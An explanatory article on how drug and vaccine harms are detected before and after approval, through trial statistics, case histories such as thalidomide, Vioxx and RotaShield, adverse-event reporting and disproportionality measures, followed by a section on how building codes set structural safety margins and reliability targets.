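A low background rate does not guarantee safety either. Hammad and colleagues describe a drug suspected of causing liver failure, which 6,000 patients have taken for six months each without a case. For those 3,000 patient-years, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 case per 1,000 patient-years. If the background rate is 1 per 100,000, the trials have ruled out only increases of a hundredfold or more. A drug that made liver failure fifty times as common would still have a 22 per cent chance of producing no cases in these trials.

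Researchers can also misread a difference that they do see. The statisticians Levin and Soukup give an example in which 500 patients take a drug for a year and 500 do not. There are six strokes in the treated group and two in the untreated group. These results are compatible with anything from slightly fewer strokes with the drug to almost two extra strokes per 100 patients. But a significance test gives a p-value of 0.28, which people often take to mean that the drug makes no difference. Levin and Soukup therefore advise reporting the range of compatible effects and generally avoiding significance tests for harms.

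### Harms that take time

Trials that meet only the minimum requirements of ICH E1 may miss a harm that begins only in the second year of treatment, however common that harm is. The guideline is based on evidence that most reactions start within the first few months, though it describes the information about timing as incomplete. In the European Union, a company may submit the one-year results after approval.

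Companies often collect longer-term data by extending a trial without a control group, so that everyone takes the drug. Levin and Soukup consider these extensions useful for reactions that rarely occur without the drug, but of limited use for most others. If a patient has a heart attack in the tenth month, nobody can tell without a control group whether the drug contributed.

Trials can also miss harms if they stop tracking patients who quit a drug, since those it harms may be more likely to quit. Levin and Soukup compare two analyses of the same three trials of roxadustat, the anaemia drug that the FDA turned down. In these trials, 1,940 patients took roxadustat and 1,940 received the standard injections. One analysis counted only deaths during treatment and added the trials together. It found 207 deaths on roxadustat and 232 on the injections. The other counted every death until the end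 of each trial and kept the trials separate in the comparison. It found 413 deaths on roxadustat and 369 on the injections, and a death rate about 17 per cent higher on roxadustat. The drug looked slightly safer than the injections in the first analysis and more dangerous in the second, largely because the second included deaths after patients had stopped treatment.

### Patients and combinations that trials leave out

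The rule of three applies separately to each group of patients. If 75 of the 1,500 people in a trial are over 80 and none of them has a reaction, the upper bound on the reaction rate for people over 80 is 4 per cent, twenty times the bound for the whole trial. The trial gives no bound for groups it excluded. The FDA asks companies to exclude patients only when there is a clear reason to, and in the final phase to enrol older people and people with other illnesses.

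Drug trials have usually left out pregnant women. *Protocol for a drugs exposure pregnancy registry for implementation in resource-limited settings* (Mehta, Clerk and colleagues, 2012) describes a register designed to fill this gap for HIV and malaria drugs. Clinics enrol women early in pregnancy, record what they take and examine the babies at birth. The register has to include women who took none of the drugs, because nobody knew the background rate of birth defects in most of the places where it would be used.

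Even fewer patients in a trial will usually be taking any particular combination of drugs. If 30 of the 1,500 patients take a certain second medicine and none of them is harmed, the risk from the pair could still be nearly 10 per cent. The FDA recommends testing a few likely combinations, such as a new cholesterol drug with existing ones.

Terfenadine, a hay-fever drug, went on sale in the United States in 1985. It was safe for most people because the liver converts nearly all of it into another substance, fexofenadine. The antifungal drug ketoconazole blocks the enzyme that does this, and the unconverted terfenadine can then cause a fatal heart rhythm. Doctors described the danger in 1990. Once researchers understood it, the manufacturer could sell fexofenadine itself, which relieves hay fever without the risk.

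### How often approved drugs turn out to have new risks

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, after a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs (32 per cent) had been affected by a total of 123 safety events: 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label), 59 FDA safety communications to doctors and patients, and only 3 withdrawals for safety reasons. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

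The rate of later safety events was 3.8 times as high for psychiatric drugs as for the comparison group. It was about twice as high for biologics, for drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline, and for drugs with accelerated approval, which usually rests on a stand-in for benefit, such as tumour size. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer events. The researchers suggest that some applications contain clearer evidence of safety, which makes a fast decision easier.

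These figures could mean that testing before sale often fails. For about a third of the drugs, doctors prescribed for years without knowing about a risk that the FDA later thought serious enough to announce. Joseph Ross, the study's senior researcher, told Scientific American that pushing for faster approvals and less regulation has consequences. But he also told The Hospitalist that the safety communications show the FDA "is doing a good job of following newly approved drugs". On this reading, monitoring after approval catches what the trials miss, and nearly all the drugs remain worth having once doctors know the risks.

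The readings are compatible, and the three withdrawals suggest that trials seldom let through a drug that nobody should take. But the 32 per cent reflects only the risks that were discovered, and a regulator that never looked for harms would score zero, so the figure is a poor guide to how many risks remain unknown. It also mixes minor problems with grave ones, as Caleb Alexander, a drug-safety researcher at Johns Hopkins, told Scientific American.

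In a newer, larger study, *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) followed 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 and found safety actions for 130 of them, or 23 per cent. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* adds that withdrawals again affected only 1.4 per cent. The total is lower partly because the researchers had followed the newest drugs for only about five years. In 2007, Congress strengthened the FDA's powers over drugs already on sale. Among drugs with an action in their first five years, the median time to that action fell from 3.1 years before the change to 1.8 after it, although the study could not show that the law was the cause. Drugs for rare diseases took much longer to show problems, as expected when few people take them.

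Cancer drugs with accelerated approval have a worse record, though on a broader measure that includes ordinary new warnings on the label. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) found later safety actions for 36 of 52 such drugs (69 per cent), but most of the actions were these label warnings. Where the FDA had required follow-up studies that included safety analyses, 12 of 13 drugs had an action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Closer study may reveal more harms, or the FDA may have required the analyses where it already expected trouble.

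### Natalizumab

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, is an antibody for multiple sclerosis, a disease in which immune cells attack the insulation around nerve fibres in the brain. The drug blocks a protein that these cells need to enter the brain. The FDA approved it in November 2004 on interim results from two large trials. Within months, doctors found three patients with progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that is often fatal. Two had multiple sclerosis and one had Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. According to *Anti-Integrin Therapy for Multiple Sclerosis*, two of the three died, and the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, withdrew the drug in February 2005.

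Three cases were enough to be noticed because PML is otherwise very rare, whereas three extra relapses of multiple sclerosis would not have stood out. The JC virus, which causes PML, infects at least half of all adults without making them ill, and it normally attacks the brain only when something such as HIV has badly weakened the immune system.

*Natalizumab treatment for multiple sclerosis* reports that the risk of PML in the trials was 1.00 per 1,000 patients after an average of about 18 monthly doses. At that rate, there was a 95 per cent chance of at least one case among the roughly 3,000 people treated. The trials were therefore large enough to detect PML, but the FDA approved the drug before they had run long enough.

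Researchers re-examined the trial patients and found no further cases of PML. Natalizumab returned in 2006 because it was so effective against relapses, but it had a boxed warning, and doctors and patients had to enrol in TOUCH, a programme that informs them about PML. Cases kept appearing as more people took the drug for longer. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* reports 42 cases by March 2010 and 566 by June 2015, when the overall risk was close to 4 per 1,000, well above the trials' estimate.

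There were enough of these cases to show which patients were most at risk. The risk is higher after two years of treatment, in patients who have taken other drugs that suppress the immune system, and above all in those with antibodies to the JC virus, a sign of past infection. *Immunological Aspects of Approved MS Therapeutics* puts the risk below 0.1 per 1,000 for people without the antibodies and at up to 23 per 1,000 for people with all three risk factors. Three cases in a trial of 3,000 patients would have been too few to distinguish these groups.

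Doctors now measure the antibody level about every six months, since some patients who begin without antibodies later test positive. Glenn, Berger and McEntire (2025), in *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*, put the risk of PML at 1 in 10,000 for patients who test negative and 1 in 113 for patients with a high level after two to four years on the drug. They recommend frequent brain scans for patients who have the antibodies and stay on treatment, because a scan can reveal PML before symptoms start. Exactly how natalizumab allows the virus to cause PML is still uncertain, but doctors know enough to tell some patients that the drug is fairly safe for them and to advise others to stop taking it.

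## How adverse-event reporting finds harms after release, and which it misses

Adverse-event reporting depends on people recognizing that a drug may have caused a harm. Doctors linked natalizumab to PML, a rare brain infection, after only three cases, but they took four years to link the sedative thalidomide to harm in unborn children. Governments built most of today's reporting systems after thalidomide, which also led Congress to require evidence that drugs work.

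The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide widely in 1957. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, companies marketed it in 46 countries, advertised it as completely safe and gave doctors free samples for women with morning sickness. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes a short letter to the *British Medical Journal* from Leslie Florence, which was an early warning of possible effects on nerves. Florence's patients, who had taken the drug for between eight months and two years, complained of tingling in the feet and then the hands, cold toes and leg cramps. The symptoms subsided when the patients stopped taking it.

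Meanwhile, doctors were seeing babies with very short or missing limbs. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, questioned the parents. According to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*, one father told Lenz he suspected the tablets because he had read that they could damage nerves, and Lenz then asked another father whether his wife had taken them. Lenz warned Grünenthal and a medical conference in November 1961, and the company withdrew the drug in Germany before the end of the month. In December, William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney who had noticed the pattern independently, published a letter in *The Lancet*. He wrote that he had seen severe abnormalities in almost 20 per cent of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, and asked whether readers had seen the same.

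Thalidomide's harm was much easier to detect because it caused an unusual type of defect. In *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, Lenz and Knapp (1962) reported that this defect affected 0.17 per cent of newborns in Hamburg, while other malformations had not become more common. Perhaps 2 or 3 per cent of all babies have some serious defect, so an extra 0.17 percentage points would have been easy to miss in a total count. Lenz and McBride linked the defect to thalidomide without knowing how the drug caused it. Researchers did not identify the main protein that thalidomide binds to in the embryo until 2010.

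About 10,000 affected children had been born by the time companies withdrew thalidomide, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. Until then, doctors who suspected a drug was causing harm could report it only to the manufacturer or a journal. In 1964 Britain began giving doctors reply-paid yellow cards for reporting suspected reactions, and the system is still called the Yellow Card scheme. The World Health Organization (WHO) started an international programme with ten countries in 1968, because a reaction too rare to stand out in one country may be noticeable when reports from several are combined.

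### From a report to a warning

Suppose a patient's liver fails three weeks after she starts a new drug, and her doctor wonders whether the drug is responsible. The doctor can send a spontaneous report, which is an unsolicited report of a suspected harm. By international convention, it needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and an adverse event. The patient's age or initials are enough to identify her. The European Medicines Agency's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) asks people to report even when the cause is unclear or the package leaflet already lists the effect. American doctors and patients mostly report voluntarily, but drug companies must report the adverse events they learn of, within 15 days if the event is serious and the label doesn't mention it.

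Staff then translate the doctor's description into standard terms from MedDRA, a medical dictionary used by the FDA and other regulators. If one doctor writes "liver failure" and another "the liver shut down", both reports should end up under the same term. But coding can obscure a pattern if some related cases go under liver failure and others under jaundice. Databases also contain duplicates, since a patient and the manufacturer may each report the same case.

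Analysts search the database for a signal, a pattern that suggests a product may cause harm and that deserves investigation. When they find one, medical assessors read the individual reports. They check whether the timing makes sense, whether the problem went away when the patient stopped the drug and returned if they took it again, and whether something else, such as viral hepatitis, could explain it. Assessors also consider mechanism, and take a suspected reaction more seriously if the drug is known to act on the organ concerned.

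Assessors can disagree, especially about deaths, because once a patient has died no one can check whether stopping the product would have helped. In November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then one of the FDA's chief vaccine regulators, wrote in a memo that Covid-19 vaccines had caused at least 10 of 96 child deaths reported between 2021 and 2024. *Manufacturing a scandal*, an opinion article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, objects that the memo contained no clinical evidence for the claim.

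For most signals, the next step is a study in which researchers count all the people who took the drug as well as those who were harmed. They can then compare the rate of liver failure, for example, among users with the rate in similar people who don't take the drug. Depending on the result, the regulator may do nothing, add a warning to the label, restrict who can take the drug or remove it from sale, though removal is rare among new American drugs.

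### Measuring disproportion

No regulator has enough staff to look for patterns by reading millions of reports. Many therefore use the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular harm with the share for all other drugs. In this invented example, the new drug has 500 reports and the rest of the database has a million:

| | Liver failure | Other events | All reports |
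|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 20 | b = 480 | 500 |
| All other drugs | c = 4,000 | d = 996,000 | 1,000,000 |

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = (20 / 500) ÷ (4,000 / 1,000,000) = 4% ÷ 0.4% = 10

If the new drug's reports followed the general pattern, about 2 of the 500 would mention liver failure. Instead, 20 do, a ratio of 10. In 2001, Stephen Evans and colleagues proposed a widely used screening rule that flags a drug and reaction when there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and the result of a chi-squared test is above 4. The chi-squared threshold rules out most differences due to chance.

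The ratio is unstable when there are few reports. If a drug has ten reports and one mentions liver failure, that single report produces a ratio of 25. Bayesian methods reduce this problem by pulling small counts towards the general pattern. The WHO programme's method adds half a report to both the observed and the expected number. The ratio for the single case then falls to 1.5 ÷ 0.54, or about 2.8, while the ratio for the 20 cases is still 20.5 ÷ 2.5, or about 8.2.

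The table doesn't record how many people took the drug, so a ratio of 10 does not mean that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely. If 6 per cent of cases reach the database, 20 reports represent about 333 cases. With the same ratio of 10, the risk would be about 1 in 60 if 20,000 people took the drug and about 1 in 60,000 if 20 million did.

The ratio can also change when the risk doesn't. If the drug also causes nausea and patients send in 4,500 reports of it, the drug's total rises to 5,000 reports, the share mentioning liver failure falls to 0.4 per cent, and the ratio drops to 1. If newspaper coverage instead leads doctors to report three times as many of the liver failures, the ratio rises to nearly 28, even though the number of cases hasn't changed.

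Reports about another drug can also hide a signal, which analysts call masking. Suppose an older drug known to damage the liver adds 36,000 reports of liver failure to the comparison group. Liver failure's share of that group's reports rises to 3.9 per cent, so the new drug's 4 per cent looks ordinary.

Statistical masking has become a political issue in the United States. Lucas (2026), in *Senate Report*, describes an interim report from a subcommittee chaired by the Republican senator Ron Johnson. It alleges that officials ignored dozens of signals for Covid-19 vaccines that an FDA scientist, Ana Szarfman, had found with a method that corrected for masking. Masking is a real limitation, and regulators have good reason to correct for it. But a statistical signal is only a reason to investigate, so the number of signals is weak evidence of how many harms the vaccines caused.

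### A bowel obstruction and a heart attack

In 1990, the United States set up a separate system for vaccines, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). KFF's *How Does the Federal Government Monitor Vaccine Safety?* traces it to a 1986 law that Congress passed after a wave of lawsuits against vaccine makers. The best-known success of VAERS involved RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants.

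The FDA licensed RotaShield in August 1998. In the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants on placebo had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Chance could easily explain the difference. By July 1999 VAERS had received 15 reports of the condition in vaccinated infants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suspended its recommendation of the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

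Fifteen reports were not many. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and intussusception put roughly 51 of every 100,000 infants in hospital each year. Chance alone should therefore have produced about 15 cases in the week after a dose:

1,500,000 × (7 / 365) × (51 / 100,000) ≈ 15

Only 12 of the 15 reported infants had fallen ill within a week of vaccination. But officials knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see, so the true number was probably well above 15. The pattern was also suspicious, because 13 of the 15 cases followed the first dose, given at about two months, when intussusception is uncommon.

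The CDC then ran a study with a comparison group. In the two weeks after the first dose, the risk was 20 to 30 times the expected level, according to *Jablonowski Testimony*, an otherwise critical statement to a Senate committee about American vaccine monitoring. Researchers eventually estimated about 1 extra case per 10,000 infants. Rotavirus was then killing several hundred thousand young children a year, mostly in poor countries, where a vaccine with that risk would have prevented far more deaths than it caused. In the United States, few children died of rotavirus, so the vaccine's benefit was smaller relative to its risk.

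The next manufacturers knew to look for intussusception. Merck tested RotaTeq in about 68,000 infants, and GlaxoSmithKline tested Rotarix in about 63,000. In Merck's trial, six vaccinated infants and five on placebo developed intussusception within six weeks of a dose. In GlaxoSmithKline's, six vaccinated infants and seven on placebo developed it within a month. None of the 34,000 infants who received RotaTeq developed it in the six weeks after the first dose. By the rule of three, the risk in that period was probably below 1 in 11,000, which only just excludes a risk as large as RotaShield's. Later monitoring found that both vaccines cause intussusception, in about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000 infants. At a risk of 1 in 50,000, the RotaTeq trial would have had less than one extra case on average.

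Rofecoxib, an arthritis drug sold as Vioxx, did much more damage, and adverse-event reports helped little in detecting that damage. Merck designed rofecoxib from an understanding of how aspirin works. The drug blocked the form of the enzyme that makes prostaglandins in inflamed tissue and largely spared the form that protects the stomach. The FDA approved it in 1999, and more than 80 million people eventually took it.

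When an arthritis patient in her sixties has a heart attack, her doctor has no particular reason to suspect a painkiller. In the trial that settled whether the painkiller rofecoxib raised this risk, 1.50 of every 100 patients taking it had a heart attack, stroke or similar event each year, compared with 0.78 on placebo. A doctor with 20 such patients on the drug would expect one such event about every three years, and about every six years if none of them took it. Nobody could notice that difference from a single practice. Because so few doctors suspected the drug, there was little in the adverse-event database for a statistician to find.

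Trials found the harm because they had comparison groups. In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis found several times as many heart attacks on rofecoxib as on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, and the trial had no placebo group that could rule this out. Some pharmacologists suspected rofecoxib itself, because drugs of its type also reduce a prostaglandin-like substance that helps prevent clots. A placebo-controlled trial, designed to test whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps, settled the question. By 2004, 46 of the 1,287 people on the drug had suffered a heart attack or other clotting event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on placebo, and Merck withdrew it. In 2005 the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the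 United States.

Reporting therefore works best when a harm is distinctive, appears soon after use and is rare among people who haven't used the product, because a doctor can then connect the harm with the product without a control group. RotaShield's harm met all three conditions well enough. Rofecoxib's was neither distinctive nor rare among people who hadn't taken the drug, and many of its victims had been taking it for months. A harm that misses some conditions can still be noticed if it meets one extremely well. The babies harmed by thalidomide were born seven or eight months after their mothers took it, but the defect was so unusual that doctors looked for a cause. The delay still meant that many more women had taken the drug by the time the first affected babies were born.

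### How much goes unreported

Reporting systems miss most adverse drug reactions, including serious ones. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official system. In the median study, 94 per cent had gone unreported. In the 19 studies that looked for a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was still 85 per cent.

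Multiplying every count of reports by 17 would not reliably correct for under-reporting. Estimates of under-reporting from the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent, so the right multiplier could be anywhere from about 6 to 50, or outside that range. The proportional reporting ratio would be unaffected if doctors reported the same share of every reaction to every drug, but they report more about new drugs and about harms in the news.

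In 1976 Bill Inman, who helped to set up the Yellow Card scheme, listed doctors' reasons for not reporting adverse reactions and called them the seven deadly sins. Researchers have since added to the list. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues looked for these reasons in 65 newer studies for *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (2023). Ignorance of what to report or how, including the belief that only serious reactions count, came up in 86 per cent of the studies, and lethargy, including lack of time, in 85 per cent. In the studies that mentioned each reason, about a third of the health workers surveyed gave it.

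In 45 per cent of the studies García-Abeijon and colleagues reviewed, health workers feared looking foolish if they reported a mere suspicion, and in 34 per cent they thought it nearly impossible to be certain that a drug was to blame. Reporting systems don't require that much proof. Almost half the studies also mentioned a belief that only well-tolerated drugs reach the market. The group found little change since its previous review in 2009.

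Training healthcare professionals seems to increase reporting, although the evidence is weak. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024), a Cochrane review, found 15 studies of ways to do this. Education sessions combined with a reminder card and a report form roughly tripled the number of reports (plausible range 1.5 to 6 times). Reports about new drugs rose almost ninefold in two of the studies. Adding questions about drug reactions to a hospital discharge form doubled reporting in one study. The evidence on payments and fines was too poor to support a conclusion.

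A hospital that reports 6 per cent of reactions would still miss more than four in five if it tripled its reporting. The gain may also fade, as the effect of training did in studies that García-Abeijon and colleagues cite. None of the studies in the Cochrane review counted false reports, so it is unclear how much of the increase was useful. Legal duties don't solve the problem on their own. Manufacturers, who send more than 95 per cent of American reports about medical devices, must meet deadlines, yet RAPS describes research in which nearly 30 per cent of the reports were late or lacked the dates needed to check whether they were on time.

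### Searching medical records

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by looking for harms in records that doctors, pharmacies and insurers already keep. In this approach, called active surveillance, a heart attack enters the data even if nobody suspects that a drug caused it. The 2007 law that strengthened the FDA's powers also required the agency to build such a system. IntuitionLabs' *The FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Explained* places the law among several reforms that followed the withdrawal of rofecoxib and other drugs.

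The FDA's system, Sentinel, began as a pilot in 2009 and came into full use in 2016. Partner insurers and health systems keep their own records but store a copy in a common format. To investigate a drug, the FDA specifies which patients count as new users, which drug to compare it with, which diagnoses to look for and for how long. It sends the same computer program to each partner, which runs it and returns summary results. The FDA then has both the number of people harmed and the number who took the drug.

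For example, a Sentinel study published in 2014 covered more than 500,000 first doses of RotaTeq. Researchers compared infants' risk of intussusception soon after vaccination with the same infants' risk a little later, so that lasting differences between children could not distort the result. They found about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses, too few for Merck's trial to detect.

Regulators can also use records to check a concern raised by reports. After the FDA approved dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots, in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. The older alternative, warfarin, also causes bleeding, but doctors had known that for decades and seldom reported it. When the FDA checked insurance records through the Sentinel pilot, it found that new users of dabigatran had stomach and bowel bleeding less than half as often as new users of warfarin.

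That comparison had its own weakness, because doctors choose who gets which drug and the analysis didn't adjust for differences between the two groups. A later FDA study of about 134,000 older patients matched the groups more carefully. It found 28 per cent more major stomach and bowel bleeding on dabigatran, but much less bleeding in the brain.

Active surveillance also misses whatever the records leave out, such as aspirin bought without a prescription or a symptom that never led to a doctor's visit. In most studies, researchers must first decide which harm to look for. Reports are still useful because a doctor or parent can describe a harm that nobody thought to search for, as happened with thalidomide.

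The two methods work best together, although either can produce the first signal. CIDRAP's *Why the FDA tried to bury studies showing vaccines are safe* describes how the CDC noticed in linked health records that Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis, was more common after the shingles vaccine Shingrix than after an older one. A larger study of Medicare records then confirmed the risk, at about three extra cases per million doses.

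### The US database in 2026

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform, publicly searchable online, meant to replace seven databases that together processed about 6 million reports a year. It first covered drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food, and the agency planned to add medical devices, human food and tobacco products by the end of May. The FDA had already begun publishing drug reports daily instead of quarterly in August 2025, according to HealthDay's *FDA Now Providing Daily Updates on Adverse Events* (2025).

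The way reports enter the system has changed much less. The launch did not alter what companies must submit, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) by the law firm Morgan Lewis. AEMS displays VAERS data, but VAERS keeps its own website and reporting rules, as Fiscus notes in *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* (2026).

Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, found 32.8 million drug reports on launch day, about 2.1 million of them received in 2025. Consumers had sent 48 per cent, and 49 per cent came from health professionals, a category that now includes manufacturers' submissions. The patient's age was missing from 38.5 per cent of reports, which makes it harder to tell whether a harm is unusual for the people affected. Humira, a widely used arthritis drug, had the most reports, at over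 660,000. That total depends on how many people take the drug and for how long, as well as on any danger it poses, and the database has no reliable count of users to help separate the effect of use from that of danger.

The FDA warns the database's users about these limits and tells them that the reports are unverified. Fiscus expects easier access to lead to more claims of vaccine injury despite these warnings.

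The US government is also trying to increase reporting. *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* (Aboulenein, 2026) describes measures announced in October by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who spent years questioning vaccine safety before taking office. They include a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected vaccine injuries and a requirement that electronic health records capture them. Capturing injuries better in medical records could help researchers who also know how many people were vaccinated. There is much less evidence for payments, and the Cochrane review did not cover vaccines.

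## How building codes make structures safe with incomplete theory

Engineers rely on tests of beams and columns, and on the record of earlier buildings. A building code, the set of rules for structures that a state or city adopts by law, lets them apply that evidence to buildings that don't exist yet. They can't put a building through anything like a drug trial, because they usually build each design only once and nobody loads a finished office block until it collapses to measure its strength. Waiting for reports of harm is a poor alternative, since one failure can kill everyone inside.

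### What a code contains

A designer starts with the loads. Dead load is the weight of the building itself, and live load is the weight of people, furniture and other things that come and go. American codes set the live load for offices at 50 pounds per square foot. Snow and wind loads come from weather records, and each is typically set at the value with a 1 in 50 chance of being exceeded in any year. A building that stands for 50 years therefore has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of meeting a heavier snow load than the one in the code, so it needs reserve strength.

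Ellingwood notes in *A Comparison of General Design and Load Requirements in Building Codes* (1999) that some live loads in building codes have not changed since the beginning of the twentieth century, before anyone had surveyed what floors carry. Codes also require different loads for the same structure. For a floor beam in an office with columns 9.8 metres apart, the US standard required a live load of 1.4 kilopascals, Canada's 1.5, the European one 1.8 and Mexico City's 2.2. The resulting buildings differ less than these figures suggest, because each code combines its loads with its own safety margins.

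The code then lists permitted materials and gives formulas for the strength of each part. Some formulas come from mechanics, and others are little more than curves fitted to test results. The National Bureau of Standards' *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion* (1980), by Bruce Ellingwood and three other engineers, compared the formulas with the strength of real members. Engineers understood how reinforced concrete bends well. With a common grade of steel, beams were on average 5 per cent stronger in bending than the formula predicted, with a standard deviation of 11 per cent of the average. Engineers understood shear, which splits a beam diagonally near its supports, much less well. Beams without stirrups, the loops of steel that hold such a crack together, were on average 7 per cent weaker than the formula predicted, and the scatter was almost twice as large.

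Codes deal with this partly by requiring stirrups in most beams. This is a prescriptive rule, which specifies what the builder must put in. A performance requirement specifies a result, such as a floor sagging by no more than 1/360 of its span under the live load, and lets the designer choose how to achieve it. Prescriptive rules suit ordinary construction because a carpenter can space wall studs 16 inches apart, and an inspector can check them with a tape measure, without either calculating what the wall will carry.

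But prescriptive rules make it hard to use new materials or methods. Officials can therefore usually accept an unlisted one if the designer shows, by calculation or test, that it performs at least as well as the listed ones. This works only if someone can predict or measure its performance.

Codes also provide for checking. Local officials review the drawings, and inspectors visit the site at set stages, for example to check the reinforcing bars before concrete covers them. In the United States, a licensed engineer must sign and seal the structural drawings for most large buildings. If the design is negligent, the client can sue the engineer and the state can withdraw the licence. The engineer is competent to notice when the standard rules don't fit an unusual building, and these penalties give a strong personal incentive to do so.

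### The factor of safety

For much of the twentieth century, designers used a single safety margin for each material. They calculated the stress that the expected loads would cause and kept it below a fixed fraction of the stress at which the material would fail. They could load steel beams to about two-thirds of the stress at which steel begins to stretch permanently, a safety factor of 1.5. They could load timber to only a fifth to a quarter of the strength of small, flawless samples, a factor of 4 or 5, because real timber has knots and weakens under loads that last for years.

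According to the National Bureau of Standards study, these fractions reflected the profession's feeling about how variable each material was. The same margin had to cover every source of error, and a designer didn't need to know how much of it each source would use.

A single factor of safety can greatly overstate the margin when two loads oppose each other. In the study's example, a tower's material can bear 200 pounds per square inch of tension before it cracks. The tower's weight puts 400 pounds per square inch of compression on the base, and the design wind puts 500 of tension on the windward side. The net tension is 100, half the strength, so the factor of safety appears to be 2. But if the wind load is only 20 per cent higher than expected, the wind's tension rises to 600, the net tension reaches 200 and the tower cracks. According to the study, engineers have attributed the failure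 of cooling towers at Ferrybridge in England to this problem.

### The reliability index

From the 1960s, researchers developed a method that treats strength and load as separate uncertain quantities. It measures safety with the reliability index, written β:

β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so β is the average gap between strength and load, counted in standard deviations of that gap. If strength and load are independent and both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the probability that the load exceeds the strength is

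P = Φ(−β)

where Φ(−β) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its centre.

Suppose a beam has a mean strength of 200, with a standard deviation of 20, and the largest load on it in 50 years has a mean of 110, with a standard deviation of 22.4. The gap between strength and load then has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of √(20² + 22.4²), or about 30, so β is about 3 and the probability of failure is about 1 in 740.

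In this example, the mean strength is 1.8 times the mean load. If the load were twice as variable, that ratio would stay the same, but β would fall to 1.8 and the probability of failure would rise to about 1 in 30. A single factor of safety doesn't reflect this difference in risk.

Designers rarely calculate β themselves. Code committees do it for them and convert the results into factors for use in a simple inequality:

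φRₙ ≥ γ₁Q₁ + γ₂Q₂ + …

Rₙ is the strength calculated from the code's formula, and the resistance factor φ, usually below 1, reduces it. Each Q is the effect of one load, and the load factor γ, usually above 1, increases it. The factors are further from 1 where the uncertainty is greater. The 1980 study recommended load factors of 1.2 for dead load and 1.6 for live load. If a beam carries a dead load of 40 and a live load of 50, the factored loads total 1.2 × 40 + 1.6 × 50 = 128. With a φ of 0.85, the beam needs a calculated strength of at least 151.

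The designer repeats the check for several combinations of loads. One combines the full wind load with only half the live load, since a record storm is unlikely to come when every floor is most crowded. Another multiplies the dead load by 0.9 and the wind load by 1.3, for cases where the building's weight helps hold it down. With these factors, the compression in the tower example falls to 360 and the pull rises to 650, leaving a tension of 290. This exceeds the strength of 200, so the designer would have to change the tower.

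### Setting the target by looking at old buildings

A committee can use the method to reach a given β, but somebody still has to decide how large β should be. Comparing the cost of stronger buildings with the harm they would prevent is difficult because the data are poor and the comparison requires a price on human life. Ellingwood's group instead calculated β for designs that the profession already considered safe enough, a procedure called calibration.

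The group started with typical beams, columns and walls that met the standards of 1979, in steel, concrete, aluminium, masonry and laminated timber. It gathered statistics on their strength and the loads, using judgement where data were missing, and calculated β for each. The results ranged from 1.5 for some metal members in tension to more than 7 for some brick walls, but many common members were between 2.5 and 3. The group then chose target values of β representative of existing practice and searched for the load factors that would bring designs closest to those targets across many combinations of load.

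| Loads acting together | Target β | Calculated probability of failure in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Dead load with live load or snow | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| Dead and live load with wind | 2.5 | 1 in 160 |
| Dead and live load with earthquake | 1.75 | 1 in 25 |

The old rules gave lower values of β for wind and earthquakes than for loads from crowds and furniture, though nobody had deliberately chosen this difference. The group kept the lower values because structures did not seem to be having problems. It suspected that real buildings were safer than the calculation implied, partly because walls and cladding share the load. It left the profession to decide whether to find better evidence for this, raise the wind and earthquake factors, or accept the difference.

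Engineers' habits also influenced the factors directly. The best dead-load factor was about 1.1, but the group used 1.2 because it doubted that engineers would accept a factor that low.

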